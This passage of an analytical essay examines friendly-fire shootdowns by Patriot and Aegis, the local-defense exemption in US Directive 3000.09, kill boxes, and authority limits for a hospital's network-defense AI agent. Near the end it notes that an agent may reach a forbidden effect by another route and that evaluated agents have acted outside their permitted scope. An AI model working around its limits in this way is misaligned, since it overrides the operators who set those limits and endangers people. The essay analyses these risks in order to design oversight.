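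The error rate depends heavily on what one counts. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements, or 18 percent. Scharre counts three incidents in 12, or 25 percent, but one of his three is an American F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar, so Hawley's figure better measures Patriot's own mistakes. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the opening phase of the war, so Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that with so many encounters, even very unlikely failures could kill friendly crews. It also criticized a largely automatic way of operating and training that taught crews to trust the software.

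The same task force called the missile defense a "substantial success". Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at coalition forces, and Patriots engaged all nine successfully. The battery that had shot down the Tornado accounted for about four of them.

After White's death the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defense. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more of them, so the coalition never learned how much its added protection for friendly aircraft had weakened its missile defense.

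### Hawley on supervising automatic weapons

In 2004 the general in charge of air defense training asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army then asked Hawley to study the shootdowns, and he answers that people are bad at this kind of work. When the system works correctly for long periods, they check it less. They also lose practice at controlling engagements themselves, so they are slow to understand what is happening in an emergency.

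The Army had made the task harder after 1991 by cutting training and staffing its crews with less experienced soldiers, on the common assumption that a more automatic weapon needs less skill to run. Hawley argues the opposite, because operators must understand how the computer makes its classifications if they are to overrule it. Crews instead practised set drills and qualified by completing them. Army investigators found a culture of trusting the system without question.

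Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever mode it is set to. He isn't sure that any training could adequately prepare a crew to supervise such a weapon. After 2003 the Army taught crews to question the computer's classifications and added more oversight, but he wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events didn't follow the script.

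His evidence comes from one weapon and partly from his own memory, and he has a stake in the story because he warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992. But that warning came before the shootdowns, so it is hard to dismiss as hindsight. He also does not want to abolish automatic mode. A large salvo of ballistic missiles would overwhelm a crew that insisted on approving each shot, and an operator who distrusts the system too much can lose the battle by interfering.

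### When people decided

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats when the airliner took off from an airport that the Iranian air force also used. An Iranian F-14 fighter had left at about the same time, and the ship's crew confused the two tracks. The airliner was on its normal route with its identification transponder (IFF) working. It didn't answer the ship's radio warnings, and the captain gave the order to fire.

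The Navy's investigators found that Aegis had recorded the aircraft climbing while sailors were reporting a descent. Scharre infers that more automation might have helped, because Aegis should not have fired on such a track under a well-written doctrine statement. That is plausible but untestable, and it assumes that the officers writing the statement months earlier would have thought about airliners. *Machine Failing* (2024) gives a different reason not to call this purely human error, including the Vincennes among accidents to which faulty procurement and software development contributed. Engineers determine what information the system shows the person who decides whether to fire.

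On 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in the Red Sea. The cruiser mistook jets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman for Houthi cruise missiles and fired at two of them. One jet's crew ejected just before the missile struck, and both men survived. The other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship had also targeted a third jet. The incident weakens Scharre's 2018 claim that the Aegis community had learned from the Vincennes to run a very complex weapon with few accidents.

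Investigators mainly blamed the captain. In findings quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, they said his decision to shoot was wrong given the information available to him, and "neither responsible nor prudent". The Navy relieved him of command in January 2025.

He also had poor information about the aircraft around him. The ship's IFF and its data link with the aircraft had been failing for weeks, and the sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was down. The ship had to reduce its radar coverage for a helicopter landing and restored it only shortly before the shots. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, and its crew took no part in planning that day's strikes.

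U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites a lack of joint training and of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up when a superior is making a mistake. Breaking Defense reports that investigators also faulted people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's technology. Hawley had found that Patriot crews also relied too much on their technology.

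The attempt to stop the firing also failed. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the officer on watch did not order a cease-fire until almost five minutes after the first report, according to Air Force Times. The Gettysburg had launched both missiles within about a minute, so a supervisor who needed even two minutes to react could not have prevented either launch.

The Navy later found that the IFF fault affected ships across the fleet. It has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis software and started 15 training initiatives.

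### Kuwait in 2026

Friendly fire brought down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during the US campaign against Iran. All six crew members survived. The US military blamed Kuwaiti air defenses, according to Newsbomb's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*. Suspicion first fell on Kuwait's Patriots, according to Avaz's *Tri američka aviona Boeing F-15E Strike Eagle oborio je kuvajtski borbeni avion*. The Wall Street Journal then reported that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot had fired three missiles, according to Digi24's *Cum au fost doborâte cele trei avioane americane F-15, considerate invincibile*, which also relays a second US official's view that ground-based defenses may have played some part. Until investigators publish a cause, the incident is poor evidence for or against automatic modes.

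It does show how a failure of "always" can make a failure of "never" more likely. Shortly before, an Iranian drone had struck a command post at a Kuwaiti port and killed six American soldiers, and one of the Journal's sources said that Kuwaiti forces were on alert as a result. An Army investigation has since found that the drone evaded the defenses, according to an unnamed official cited in MPR News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded U.S. defenses* (2026). A crew that knows a missed drone has just killed people may need less evidence to judge the next track hostile.

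### How far these cases count against automatic modes

A person chose to fire on the airliner, the Tornado and the Gettysburg's jets. Only the missiles that killed White launched in automatic mode, after a misunderstood human order. These cases don't show that automatic modes are safer than people. Crews switch the modes on rarely and briefly, and nobody can compare error rates because no navy or army has published how many tracks each mode has handled.

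The successes are hard to interpret for the same reason. The Houthis tried to attack US Navy ships more than 200 times between October 2023 and the Gettysburg incident, and the Navy's defenses performed very well. But the Carney's crew approved the ship's shots against ballistic missiles, and most accounts of other intercepts don't specify the engagement mode.

Patriot's record against ballistic missiles in 2003 is the clearest success for automatic engagement. Horowitz also credits the Phalanx with decades of safe use, including in the Red Sea. In 1991, however, a Phalanx in automatic mode on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at decoy chaff and hit the battleship USS Missouri. Much of the gun's safety probably comes from its short range, since a mistake can hurt a friendly aircraft only if the aircraft comes very close.

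In all these mistaken shootdowns, a person or a system misidentified the target. Requiring a person's approval helps only if that person has better information than the computer, or time to get it. The C-RAM operator who knows about the helicopter has better information. The lieutenant facing the Tornado tried to get more information and could not, so her approval added a delay but little protection.

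The case for automatic mode is therefore strongest against ballistic missiles, which leave little time to respond and resemble few friendly objects, and much weaker against aircraft. Even for ballistic missiles, the false track of 2003 is a reason to test the mode wherever a unit deploys, as Aegis crews do, because no factory test would have included that line of radars on the road to Baghdad. Crews should also stop using automatic modes that rely on IFF when the IFF fails. The Gettysburg's sailors could not have followed this rule because nobody had told them their IFF had failed.

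## The US policy exemption for local defense

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but it exempts weapons such as Patriot that defend people against sudden attacks. The current version, issued in 2023, replaced a 2012 version that had a narrower exemption.

As Horowitz notes, the directive doesn't require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. Both versions call for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and neither uses the phrase "human in the loop". Pentagon statements have added to the confusion. In June 2026 an official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.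 The official was describing current practice, which the Pentagon could change without violating the directive. In an April revision of its targeting doctrine, the Pentagon had already envisioned "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

Neither version defines "appropriate". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that US diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the setting. This is reasonable, since no single rule would suit both a ship's last-resort gun and a long-range missile. But somebody has to decide what the standard requires for each weapon. The senior officials do this for most autonomous weapons, but they don't review exempt ones.

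### Which weapons count as autonomous

The 2023 directive uses three categories:

- An autonomous weapon, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that lets operators end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.
- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

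An operator is always a person. A Patriot battery in automatic mode is an operator-supervised weapon because a person supervises it, even though nobody has to approve its shots. Semi-autonomous weapons may find, track and rank targets and time the shot, as long as a person selects what to attack.

Semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review, even when their purpose is to attack. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank doesn't. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking what the operator selected. The directive sets no limit on how long a selection lasts.

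Classification also depends on intended use. Anduril, a defense company, makes Altius drones that can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. Just Security reports that in practice an operator has had to approve each strike, so the drones count as semi-autonomous. A unit could move the drones into the autonomous category by changing only its procedure. Under the directive, senior commanders must prevent such changes unless they have specific approval.

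### The senior review

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs three approvals again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

The reviewers check that the design allows for human judgment and that the weapon finishes its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from an operator. The reviewers also look at testing, legality, and risks to people and objects that aren't targets. Before the weapon is fielded, they must confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it doesn't behave as intended.

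The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 directive excluded the legal review from such waivers. The 2023 version dropped that exclusion, though another paragraph still requires the services to conduct a legal review of every autonomous weapon they buy.

Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the US military doesn't currently authorize offensive, fully autonomous weapons. The text supports only the weaker conclusion that such weapons need approval. The difference mattered in 2026, when the AI company Anthropic sought a contractual assurance that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted on being allowed any use the Pentagon considered lawful. A promise to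 follow the directive would not have given Anthropic its assurance, because the directive allows these weapons after review.

### The conditions for exemption

The local-defense exemption has five conditions, and a weapon must meet all of them.

An operator must supervise the weapon and be able to end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. The directive sets no required reaction time. A Phalanx firing 4,500 rounds a minute would fire 225 in the three seconds an alert operator might need to stop it. Whether those rounds would do unacceptable damage depends on what is behind the target.

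The targets must be materiel, meaning equipment. This rules out a weapon that selects people as targets, but on an ordinary reading it doesn't protect people inside a machine. The British Tornado and the US Navy F/A-18 that Patriots shot down in 2003 were materiel, although they had crews aboard.

The weapon must be used for local defense, a term the directive leaves undefined.

To qualify for the exemption, a system must intercept an attempted attack that is either time-critical or a saturation attack. The directive doesn't define these terms. A sensible test for "time-critical" is whether authorization would take longer than the warning time, and a saturation attack presumably involves more threats than a crew can handle one by one. Because the attack must already be under way, a strike on a launcher that might fire tomorrow doesn't qualify.

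Finally, the weapon must protect people, either at an installation or aboard a platform such as a ship.

Two further exemptions have fewer conditions. One covers operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels against materiel targets. The other covers autonomous weapons, such as a jammer that cuts a drone's radio link, that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets.

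The directive says the Pentagon's purchasing rules must require officials to document why a weapon is exempt, but it doesn't name anyone outside the program who must agree. A working group of Pentagon offices gives advice if a military service requests it. The organization that wants the weapon can therefore be the one that decides whether the weapon needs the extra review.

Exempt weapons still need realistic testing, legal review, trained operators and controls those operators can understand. If they use AI, they must also follow the department's AI principles. Exempt weapons depend on these ordinary checks more than reviewed weapons do, but a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, suggests that the Pentagon doesn't always apply its AI guidance well. The office surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects.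 According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements didn't align with the department's responsible-AI guidelines, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage.

### What the 2023 revision let through

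| Subject | 2012 | 2023 | What the change lets through without senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Anything except humans | Materiel only | Nothing new |
| Bases | Static defense of manned installations | Adds networked defense by a weapon located elsewhere | A distant launcher that protects a base using the base's radar |
| Ships, aircraft and vehicles with crews | Onboard defense only | Adds networked defense | An escort that fires automatically to protect another ship |
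| Uncrewed vehicles and vessels | No exemption for defending them | Exempt when operationally deployed | An armed drone that protects a surveillance drone |

The networked changes follow from how modern air defense works. If a missile is heading for a ship and a nearby escort has the better shot, exempting only the ship's own gun makes little sense. But a mistake can now happen far from the people the weapon is protecting, where its operators may know less about other traffic.

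The 2023 directive also dropped the 2012 requirement that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform not choose new targets if its link to the operator failed. But a weapon with a mode intended to choose its own targets after losing its link would not count as semi-autonomous, so it would need senior review or another exemption.

The revision also added a requirement that all autonomous weapons, including exempt ones, keep their engagements within an intended area as well as an intended time.

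### Why network defense falls outside

Both versions of Directive 3000.09 exclude cyberspace capabilities, so an AI agent that defends a military network, like those the Army is developing, needs neither senior review under the directive nor an exemption from it. The standard of appropriate human judgment doesn't apply to the agent either. If the hospital agent described earlier worked in an Army hospital, the directive would not limit which servers it could disconnect.

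The exclusion is sensible for most actions inside one's own network, since software that blocks an address doesn't need review by three senior officials. But it applies to a kind of tool, however severe the tool's effects. An agent that disconnected a base's air defense radar by mistake could put more people at risk than a misfiring gun, and it would still be outside the directive. Other rules on computer security and AI can apply, but they don't replace the weapons review.

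### Three hard cases

Suppose an armed drone escorts three surveillance drones and automatically shoots at aircraft that approach them. The 2012 directive required senior review for such a weapon, but the 2023 version exempts it if an operator supervises it, its targets are materiel and the drones are operationally deployed. The clause for uncrewed vehicles mentions neither local defense nor a time-critical attack, so an automatic weapon faces fewer written conditions when it protects a drone than when it protects a ship's crew. This is hard to justify, because the loss of a drone costs money while a mistaken shot at a helicopter kills people. The best argument for the clause is that an enemy could otherwise destroy uncrewed forces cheaply.

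Supervision must work even during a failure, which the directive defines to include jamming and degraded communications. Read literally, the directive requires an exempt escort to have a backup link or stop firing when it loses contact. An enemy who knew this could jam the link and then attack, which is another instance of the always/never problem.

The 2023 directive exempts a launcher far from the base it defends, so "local" can no longer mean close to the weapon. It could still mean that each shot must protect a particular base or platform. A regional network of launchers that fires at every missile crossing a border, before anyone knows where the missile is going, would be hard to fit within that meaning.

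Longer range also weakens the case for calling an attack time-critical. A missile flying at 900 m/s takes about 167 seconds to cover 150 km. The distant headquarters in the earlier example needed 84 seconds to approve a shot, and this missile would still be about 74 km away by then. A large salvo might still qualify as a saturation attack. Mistakes are also more likely to involve bystanders, because a circle with a 150 km radius covers 10,000 times the area of one with a 1.5 km radius, which is roughly the range of a Phalanx.

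The hardest case is an AI agent that assigns targets to several exempt weapons. Each gun has an operator who can stop it, but the agent decides which gun fires at which track and which guns save their ammunition. If the guns fire on these assignments without a person selecting the targets, the agent and guns together select and engage targets, which is how the directive defines an autonomous weapon. A developer might argue that the agent is only planning software, since the directive excludes systems that aren't weapons, but that argument seems weak in this case.

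Even so, the combination might remain exempt. A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms can require a new senior review if the weapon has already passed one. That rule doesn't cover exempt weapons, because the exemption depends on intended use. The Pentagon could replace a fixed automatic system with an agent that forms plans, and the three officials would not have to review the combination as long as it was still supervised and still intercepted attacks on a base. Testers would have to examine the new software, but operators who can stop each gun may not understand the agent's overall plan well enough to know when to do so.

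This case may soon arise in practice. According to NDTV, the Pentagon's AI chief said the department is building a network of AI agents for commanders, with human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision". If a person really selects every target, the weapons are semi-autonomous and the problem largely disappears. Just Security recommends that the Pentagon state which of its categories such agents fall into.

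### The policy in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to publish a new version of the directive and ordered annual reviews. Press reports in late September described the revision as still under way, and no new text appears to have become public by early December. The 2023 exemption therefore remains the published rule.

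NSPM-11 doesn't mention the exemption or the standard of human judgment. It orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to adopting AI, which could favour a wider exemption. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning people can monitor them and take corrective action. An operator-supervised weapon can meet that requirement without anyone approving each shot. The memorandum also strengthens positive control by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that US forces depend on.

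Congress may add its own rules. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported on the Senate's work in July. Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defense bill for fiscal 2027 would authorize a command for robotic and autonomous systems, with its own budget line and authority over operational testing. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, only the Senate version included the provision, and it was unclear whether the final bill would. The command would not by itself change the exemption, but exempt weapons rely heavily on testing, and an organization whose purpose is to promote these weapons would have authority over it.

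Hegseth has meanwhile changed how quickly counter-drone weapons reach the field. His memorandum of 28 September requires approvers to treat delay as an operational risk, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). A corrected copy dated 5 November mainly changed which lawyers handle the reviews. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials must record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction" and report them to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that every refusal needs a signed explanation, and that a request unanswered after 30 days goes to Hegseth's office.

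Counting delay as a risk corrects a bias against approval, since an approver may be blamed for an accident but rarely for a defense that came too late. The danger is that it also makes refusing more work than agreeing.

The memorandum shortens the months a base waits to receive a weapon, but it gives no one new permission to fire. The Pentagon's announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, leaves the rules on operational use unchanged. The memorandum therefore doesn't address authorization latency, which concerns the seconds after a drone appears.

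It could matter a great deal even for exempt weapons, because it speeds up the checks that still apply to them. Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days. Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This rule avoids duplicate work, but a safety review done at another site could miss a local problem, like the radar interference that probably caused the false missile track of 2003.

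The rules on operational use had already broadened in December 2025. Smith (2026), in *DOW Task Force Issues Updated Counter-UAS Guidance for Homeland Installations*, reports that commanders of US bases may now act against drones beyond the base boundary, and that the task force's director called unauthorized flights a surveillance threat even before they cross the boundary. Giving commanders more authority doesn't widen the exemption for machines. A drone that is only taking photographs isn't attacking, so a gun intended to shoot it down automatically would need senior review, although a jammer that cut its radio link automatically would not.

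## Zones, kill boxes and other limits on advance permission

Directive 3000.09 requires an autonomous weapon to keep its engagements within the area and time its commander intended. Commanders have long set similar limits for human pilots and gun crews. They divide the battlefield into blocks with published boundaries and hours, and inside a block a crew can act without making a call it would have to make outside the block.

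### Zones for air defense and safe passage

Two officers set most of the limits in the air. The area air defense commander directs the defense against aircraft and missiles. The airspace control authority decides who may fly where and publishes those decisions in an airspace control order, which applies for a stated period. The table is based on the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2014 manual on airspace control and, for kill boxes, their 2019 manual on fire support.

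| Measure | Who sets it | What it permits | What crews no longer have to arrange each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile engagement zone | Area air defense commander | Surface-to-air missiles normally engage the threats | Whether fighters or missiles should take a target |
| Fighter engagement zone | Area air defense commander | Fighters normally engage the threats | Whether fighters or missiles should take a target |
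| Weapons-free zone | Airspace control authority, after the air defense commander declares weapons free | Fire at anything not positively recognized as friendly | Proof that a target is hostile |
| Restricted operations zone | Airspace control authority | One activity, such as refuelling or drone flights, while other users face restrictions | Separation from each passing aircraft |
| Safe-passage corridor | Usually the airspace control authority | Friendly aircraft fly a set route past their own side's defenses | Safe passage with each battery on the way |
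| Blue kill box | The commander whose operations it supports | Aircraft attack targets on the surface | Approval from that commander, and a controller to clear each attack |
| Purple kill box | The commander whose operations it supports | Aircraft and artillery attack surface targets in the same area | The same, plus separation between each shell and each aircraft |

A request for one of these airspace measures includes the measure's start and end times. The officer who set the measure can cancel it early. In a weapons-free zone, the air defense commander can end the permission by ordering a stricter weapons control status.

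Restricted zones and corridors are negative control, because they keep friendly aircraft away from friendly weapons and don't give anyone permission to fire. Engagement zones combine both kinds of control. In a fighter zone, for example, missile batteries may fire only in self-defense or at targets that they have positively identified as hostile and that a higher authority has assigned to them. In 2003, a Patriot crew mistook a returning aircraft for a missile aimed at its radar. Because of the self-defense exception, a crew could make the same mistake inside a fighter zone.

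Corridors also work only if the batteries know about them. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff manual, staff may set up a temporary low-risk route so quickly that its dimensions never appear in the airspace control order.

### How kill boxes got their colours

A kill box is a three-dimensional area in which targets may be attacked under agreed conditions without further coordination. US aircraft first used them in the 1991 Gulf War, as squares about 30 nautical miles on a side. According to *Kill Box Update* (Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith, 2008), the term became confused in 2002, when planners labelled every square on the theatre map a kill box, although aircraft could attack only in the "open" ones. The label no longer meant that a crew could attack there, and a controller could send a crew to a kill box just to refuel.

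After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, reviewers recommended sending aircraft to kill boxes only to attack targets. A 2005 manual separated the permission from the map grid and introduced the two colours. But US forces in Korea kept their own scheme, in which colours marked layers of altitude, so a crew arriving from another theatre had to learn a different code.

Kill boxes are still in use. The *Summary of Key Changes* to the U.S. Air Force's doctrine on attacking ground forces lists a clarification of how aircraft attack inside kill boxes near friendly troops' area of control. The changes also add lessons from the war in Ukraine.

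### One kill box from request to cancellation

In an invented example, an army headquarters learns that enemy trucks are refuelling tanks in a stretch of desert. Its staff ask for a purple kill box between 20°00′ and 20°05′ north and 50°00′ and 50°05′ east, an area of about 80 square kilometres. Aircraft will stay between 15,000 and 25,000 feet, and shells must peak below 13,000 feet.

- **0500:** The staff send the request, with a valid time of 0700 and a void time of 1000.
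- **0530:** Planners check the area against the no-strike list, which names protected places such as hospitals. They find a clinic and draw a no-fire area with a radius of 1 km around it.
- **0600:** The land commander consults neighbouring commanders and approves the kill box. The airspace control authority approves the block of air above it.
- **0615:** Headquarters publishes the type, edges, altitudes and times, and liaison officers confirm that their units have them.
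- **0700:** The kill box opens. Friendly troops and aircraft that aren't taking part stay out.
- **0725:** A pilot finds six fuel trucks, identifies them as military and attacks without calling headquarters. Artillery later fires at a second group.
- **0910:** No vehicles remain, so the commander cancels the kill box 50 minutes early.
- **0918:** The last unit acknowledges the cancellation.

Headquarters spent 75 minutes on coordination so that the pilot would not have to coordinate at 0725. The altitude limits also restrict artillery fire. Without air resistance, a shell fired at 45 degrees would climb to a quarter of its range, so the 13,000-foot ceiling rules out shots at that angle from more than about 16 km away.

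Suppose friendly troops advance faster than planned. At 0830 a brigade is 12 km south of the kill box and moving at 15 km/h, so it will reach the edge at 0918. The void time of 1000 won't protect it, because the planners assumed the brigade would still be far away then. The rule that keeps friendly troops out should stop the brigade at the edge. If the commander wants it to keep moving, somebody must cancel the kill box first. A cancellation takes eight minutes to reach everyone, so the order has to go out by 0910. If a second friendly force were approaching from the north, the commander of both forces would also draw a restrictive fire line between them, which neither could fire across without coordinating with the other.

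Civilians are harder to protect. Suppose families fleeing a village drive into the kill box at 0740. The no-strike list includes the clinic but not the road, and the kill box's published boundaries and times haven't changed. The pilot is the first safeguard. The Joint Chiefs of Staff manual states that a kill box "is not authorization to fire indiscriminately into the area" and that the laws of war still apply, so the pilot should hold fire and report the cars. The commander can then add a no-fire area along the road or cancel the kill box. An artillery crew 15 km away can't see the road, so it depends on an observer or on a new order that arrives before the next shell is fired.

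The void time is most useful when communications fail. A crew whose radio breaks at 0905 never hears the cancellation, but it must still stop attacking at 1000.

### Weapons released into an area

In that example, the area limits where the pilot may attack, and the pilot decides what to attack. An autonomous weapon released into the same area makes both kinds of choice, unless someone has already selected the targets.

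But a selection can go out of date. The tank formation described earlier as a "specific target group" might scatter before the drone swarm arrives. A tank driving at 20 km/h for 20 minutes can end up anywhere within 6.7 km of its starting point. That circle covers about 140 square kilometres, nearly twice the area of the kill box above. A smaller search area would miss some of the original tanks, while a larger one would be more likely to contain vehicles that nobody selected.

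There is a reasonable case for letting the swarm continue, since a commander chose to attack those tanks and they remain military targets after they scatter. But the drones can't tell which tanks belonged to the original formation, so in practice they would attack any tank in the area. Just Security says this would arguably break the link to the human judgment behind the selection, even if the search stayed within fixed boundaries. It is also unclear whether the commander would be held accountable for an unlawful strike.

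One solution would be to give the selection itself limits like those of a kill box. If reconnaissance counted ten tanks, the commander could authorize at most ten strikes, within 3 km of the last sighting, for 15 minutes after it. In the case above, the permission would have expired before the swarm arrived, and someone would have had to look again. Some targets would escape, but a human decision would stay reasonably close to the attack.

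Ukraine has reportedly gone further. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes ten autonomous drones that flew into a field near Bakhmut in 2024 and killed at least two combatants. AI identified the targets, according to the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". The account is second-hand, and press coverage linked in the article calls the attack a one-time test.

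If the account is right, choosing the field meant choosing the targets. Whoever launched the drones had to be confident that nobody in the field was a civilian or was surrendering, and that this would remain true until the last drone struck. That confidence might be justified for a small field at the front line under constant observation, but it would be much harder to justify for an 80-square-kilometre kill box with a road through it.

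Limiting a weapon to an area can also fail to contain the harm. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports that in July 2026 operators programmed a Russian drone to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. The drone failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians, killing three. He concludes that the law relies too heavily on individual intent, since the operators had selected a category of target rather than a victim. Others hold that whoever deploys such a weapon is already responsible for taking precautions. On either view, the limits set before launch are the only human control left once jamming cuts the link to a drone.

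### Limits on an agent by asset, action, rate and time

A network has no latitude or altitude, so an AI agent's zone has to be a list of machines and of the actions it may take on them. Suppose the hospital from the earlier examples gives its agent standing authority overnight, within five limits:

- **Assets:** 400 named office laptops, and no servers or ward equipment.
- **Action:** disconnecting a laptop for one hour, and nothing else.
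- **Rate:** at most five disconnections in any ten minutes.
- **Total:** at most 20 disconnections a night.
- **Expiry:** the permission runs from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m.

To find the worst case, assume that the agent is wrong every time and uses all the authority it has. The loss can't then exceed:

number of disconnections × length of each × hourly cost of the most important machine on the list

The number of disconnections is either the nightly total or the rate multiplied by the time, whichever is smaller. If a disconnected laptop costs the hospital $60 an hour in lost work, the limits have the following effect:

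| Limits in force | Most disconnections in a night | Laptop-hours lost | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets, action and expiry | 3,200 | 3,200 | $192,000 |
| The same, plus the rate | 240 | 240 | $14,400 |
| The same, plus the total | 20 | 20 | $1,200 |

The first row assumes that the agent disconnects all 400 laptops again every hour. The total limit reduces the final figure most, but the rate limit, unlike the total limit, gives people time to intervene. If the on-call administrator needs 15 minutes to respond, the agent can disconnect only ten laptops in that time. Without a rate limit, it could use up its whole allowance in seconds.

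These limits also weaken the defense. If 40 laptops are already infected when the agent notices, it can disconnect only half of them, and that takes half an hour. The hospital could let an administrator raise the total in an emergency, but that would bring back the wait for human approval that standing authority was supposed to remove. The right total depends on whether an organization is more afraid of disconnecting too many machines or too few, so it won't be the same for a hospital and a bank.

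A count can also miss how the mistakes combine. Twenty laptops spread across the building are a nuisance, but if they include every laptop in the night pharmacy, nobody can process prescriptions. Burak Oktenli, in an article on military agents for the Modern War Institute at West Point, warns that a control that checks actions one at a time will miss such harm. The hospital could add a limit of two laptops per department, which covers this case but not every harmful combination.

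In an article that does not represent Pentagon policy, the researcher Oktenli proposes that a mechanism outside the AI model should check each action, because an attacker who can mislead the model might also persuade it that the action is allowed. Before a high-stakes action, the system would pause for a fixed time and abort if no authorization arrived. Aborting is a sensible default for a missile strike, but on a network, doing nothing can cause more damage than acting. Oktenli allows for that by letting agents act alone when the stakes are low and the action is reversible.

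The outside mechanism should also keep the count. If the hospital runs 50 copies of the agent and each counts separately, a limit of 20 becomes a limit of 1,000.

Narrow limits also make an agent easier to test. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, such as that a system's possible behaviour has known bounds. They found that agents weaken all eight. They think the evidence can't support broad claims about how such a system will behave, but could support narrower ones, such as claims about a bounded mission, if testing methods mature. They also recommend expiry conditions for any remaining uncertainty. An agent that keeps a memory changes from week to week, so the hospital should put an expiry date on the agent's test results as well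 as its permission.

### Why an agent's boundary is weaker

A kill box is only a set of lines on a map, so a pilot who misreads a coordinate can bomb outside it. But weapons also have physical limits. A shell can't travel beyond its range, and a drone can fly only until its battery runs out. Ten single-use drones can make at most ten strikes, whatever their software does.

The hospital's agent has no such backstop. Its boundary consists of software and permissions, and one wrong entry can extend it to every machine in the building. However, software can check every action against the current list, and an administrator can change that list in seconds, whereas it took eight minutes for everyone to hear that the kill box had closed. The software will still enforce a wrong list as reliably as a right one.

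An agent can also look for another way to reach its goal. If the hospital forbids it to disconnect a server but lets it edit firewall rules, it might block all traffic to the server, which has the same effect. Limits therefore have to cover effects as well as specific commands. Richard and colleagues point out that agents may select their own tools while running and that subagents can join a system after it is certified, so a deployed agent may have options that nobody tested. In 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI and Anthropic acted outside their permitted scope.

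In 2002, the term "kill box" caused confusion because it stood for both a place and a permission. Inventory labels can cause the same confusion. Suppose the list of machines an agent may disconnect includes every machine tagged "office" in the inventory. A clerk who tags a ward computer "office" so that the right department pays for it unknowingly authorizes the agent to disconnect it.

Finally, boundaries on a network can overlap with other people's systems, and the overlap is harder to see than it would be on a map. One of the 400 laptops might belong to a contractor who uses it to monitor dialysis machines at another hospital. It is on the list, and disconnecting it is within every limit, but the harm could far exceed $60 an hour and would fall on patients elsewhere. The hospital could look for such cases as Aegis crews do when they test their rules with the weapons disabled. For a few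 weeks, the agent would only record which laptops it would have disconnected, and someone would ask each laptop's user what would have stopped working.

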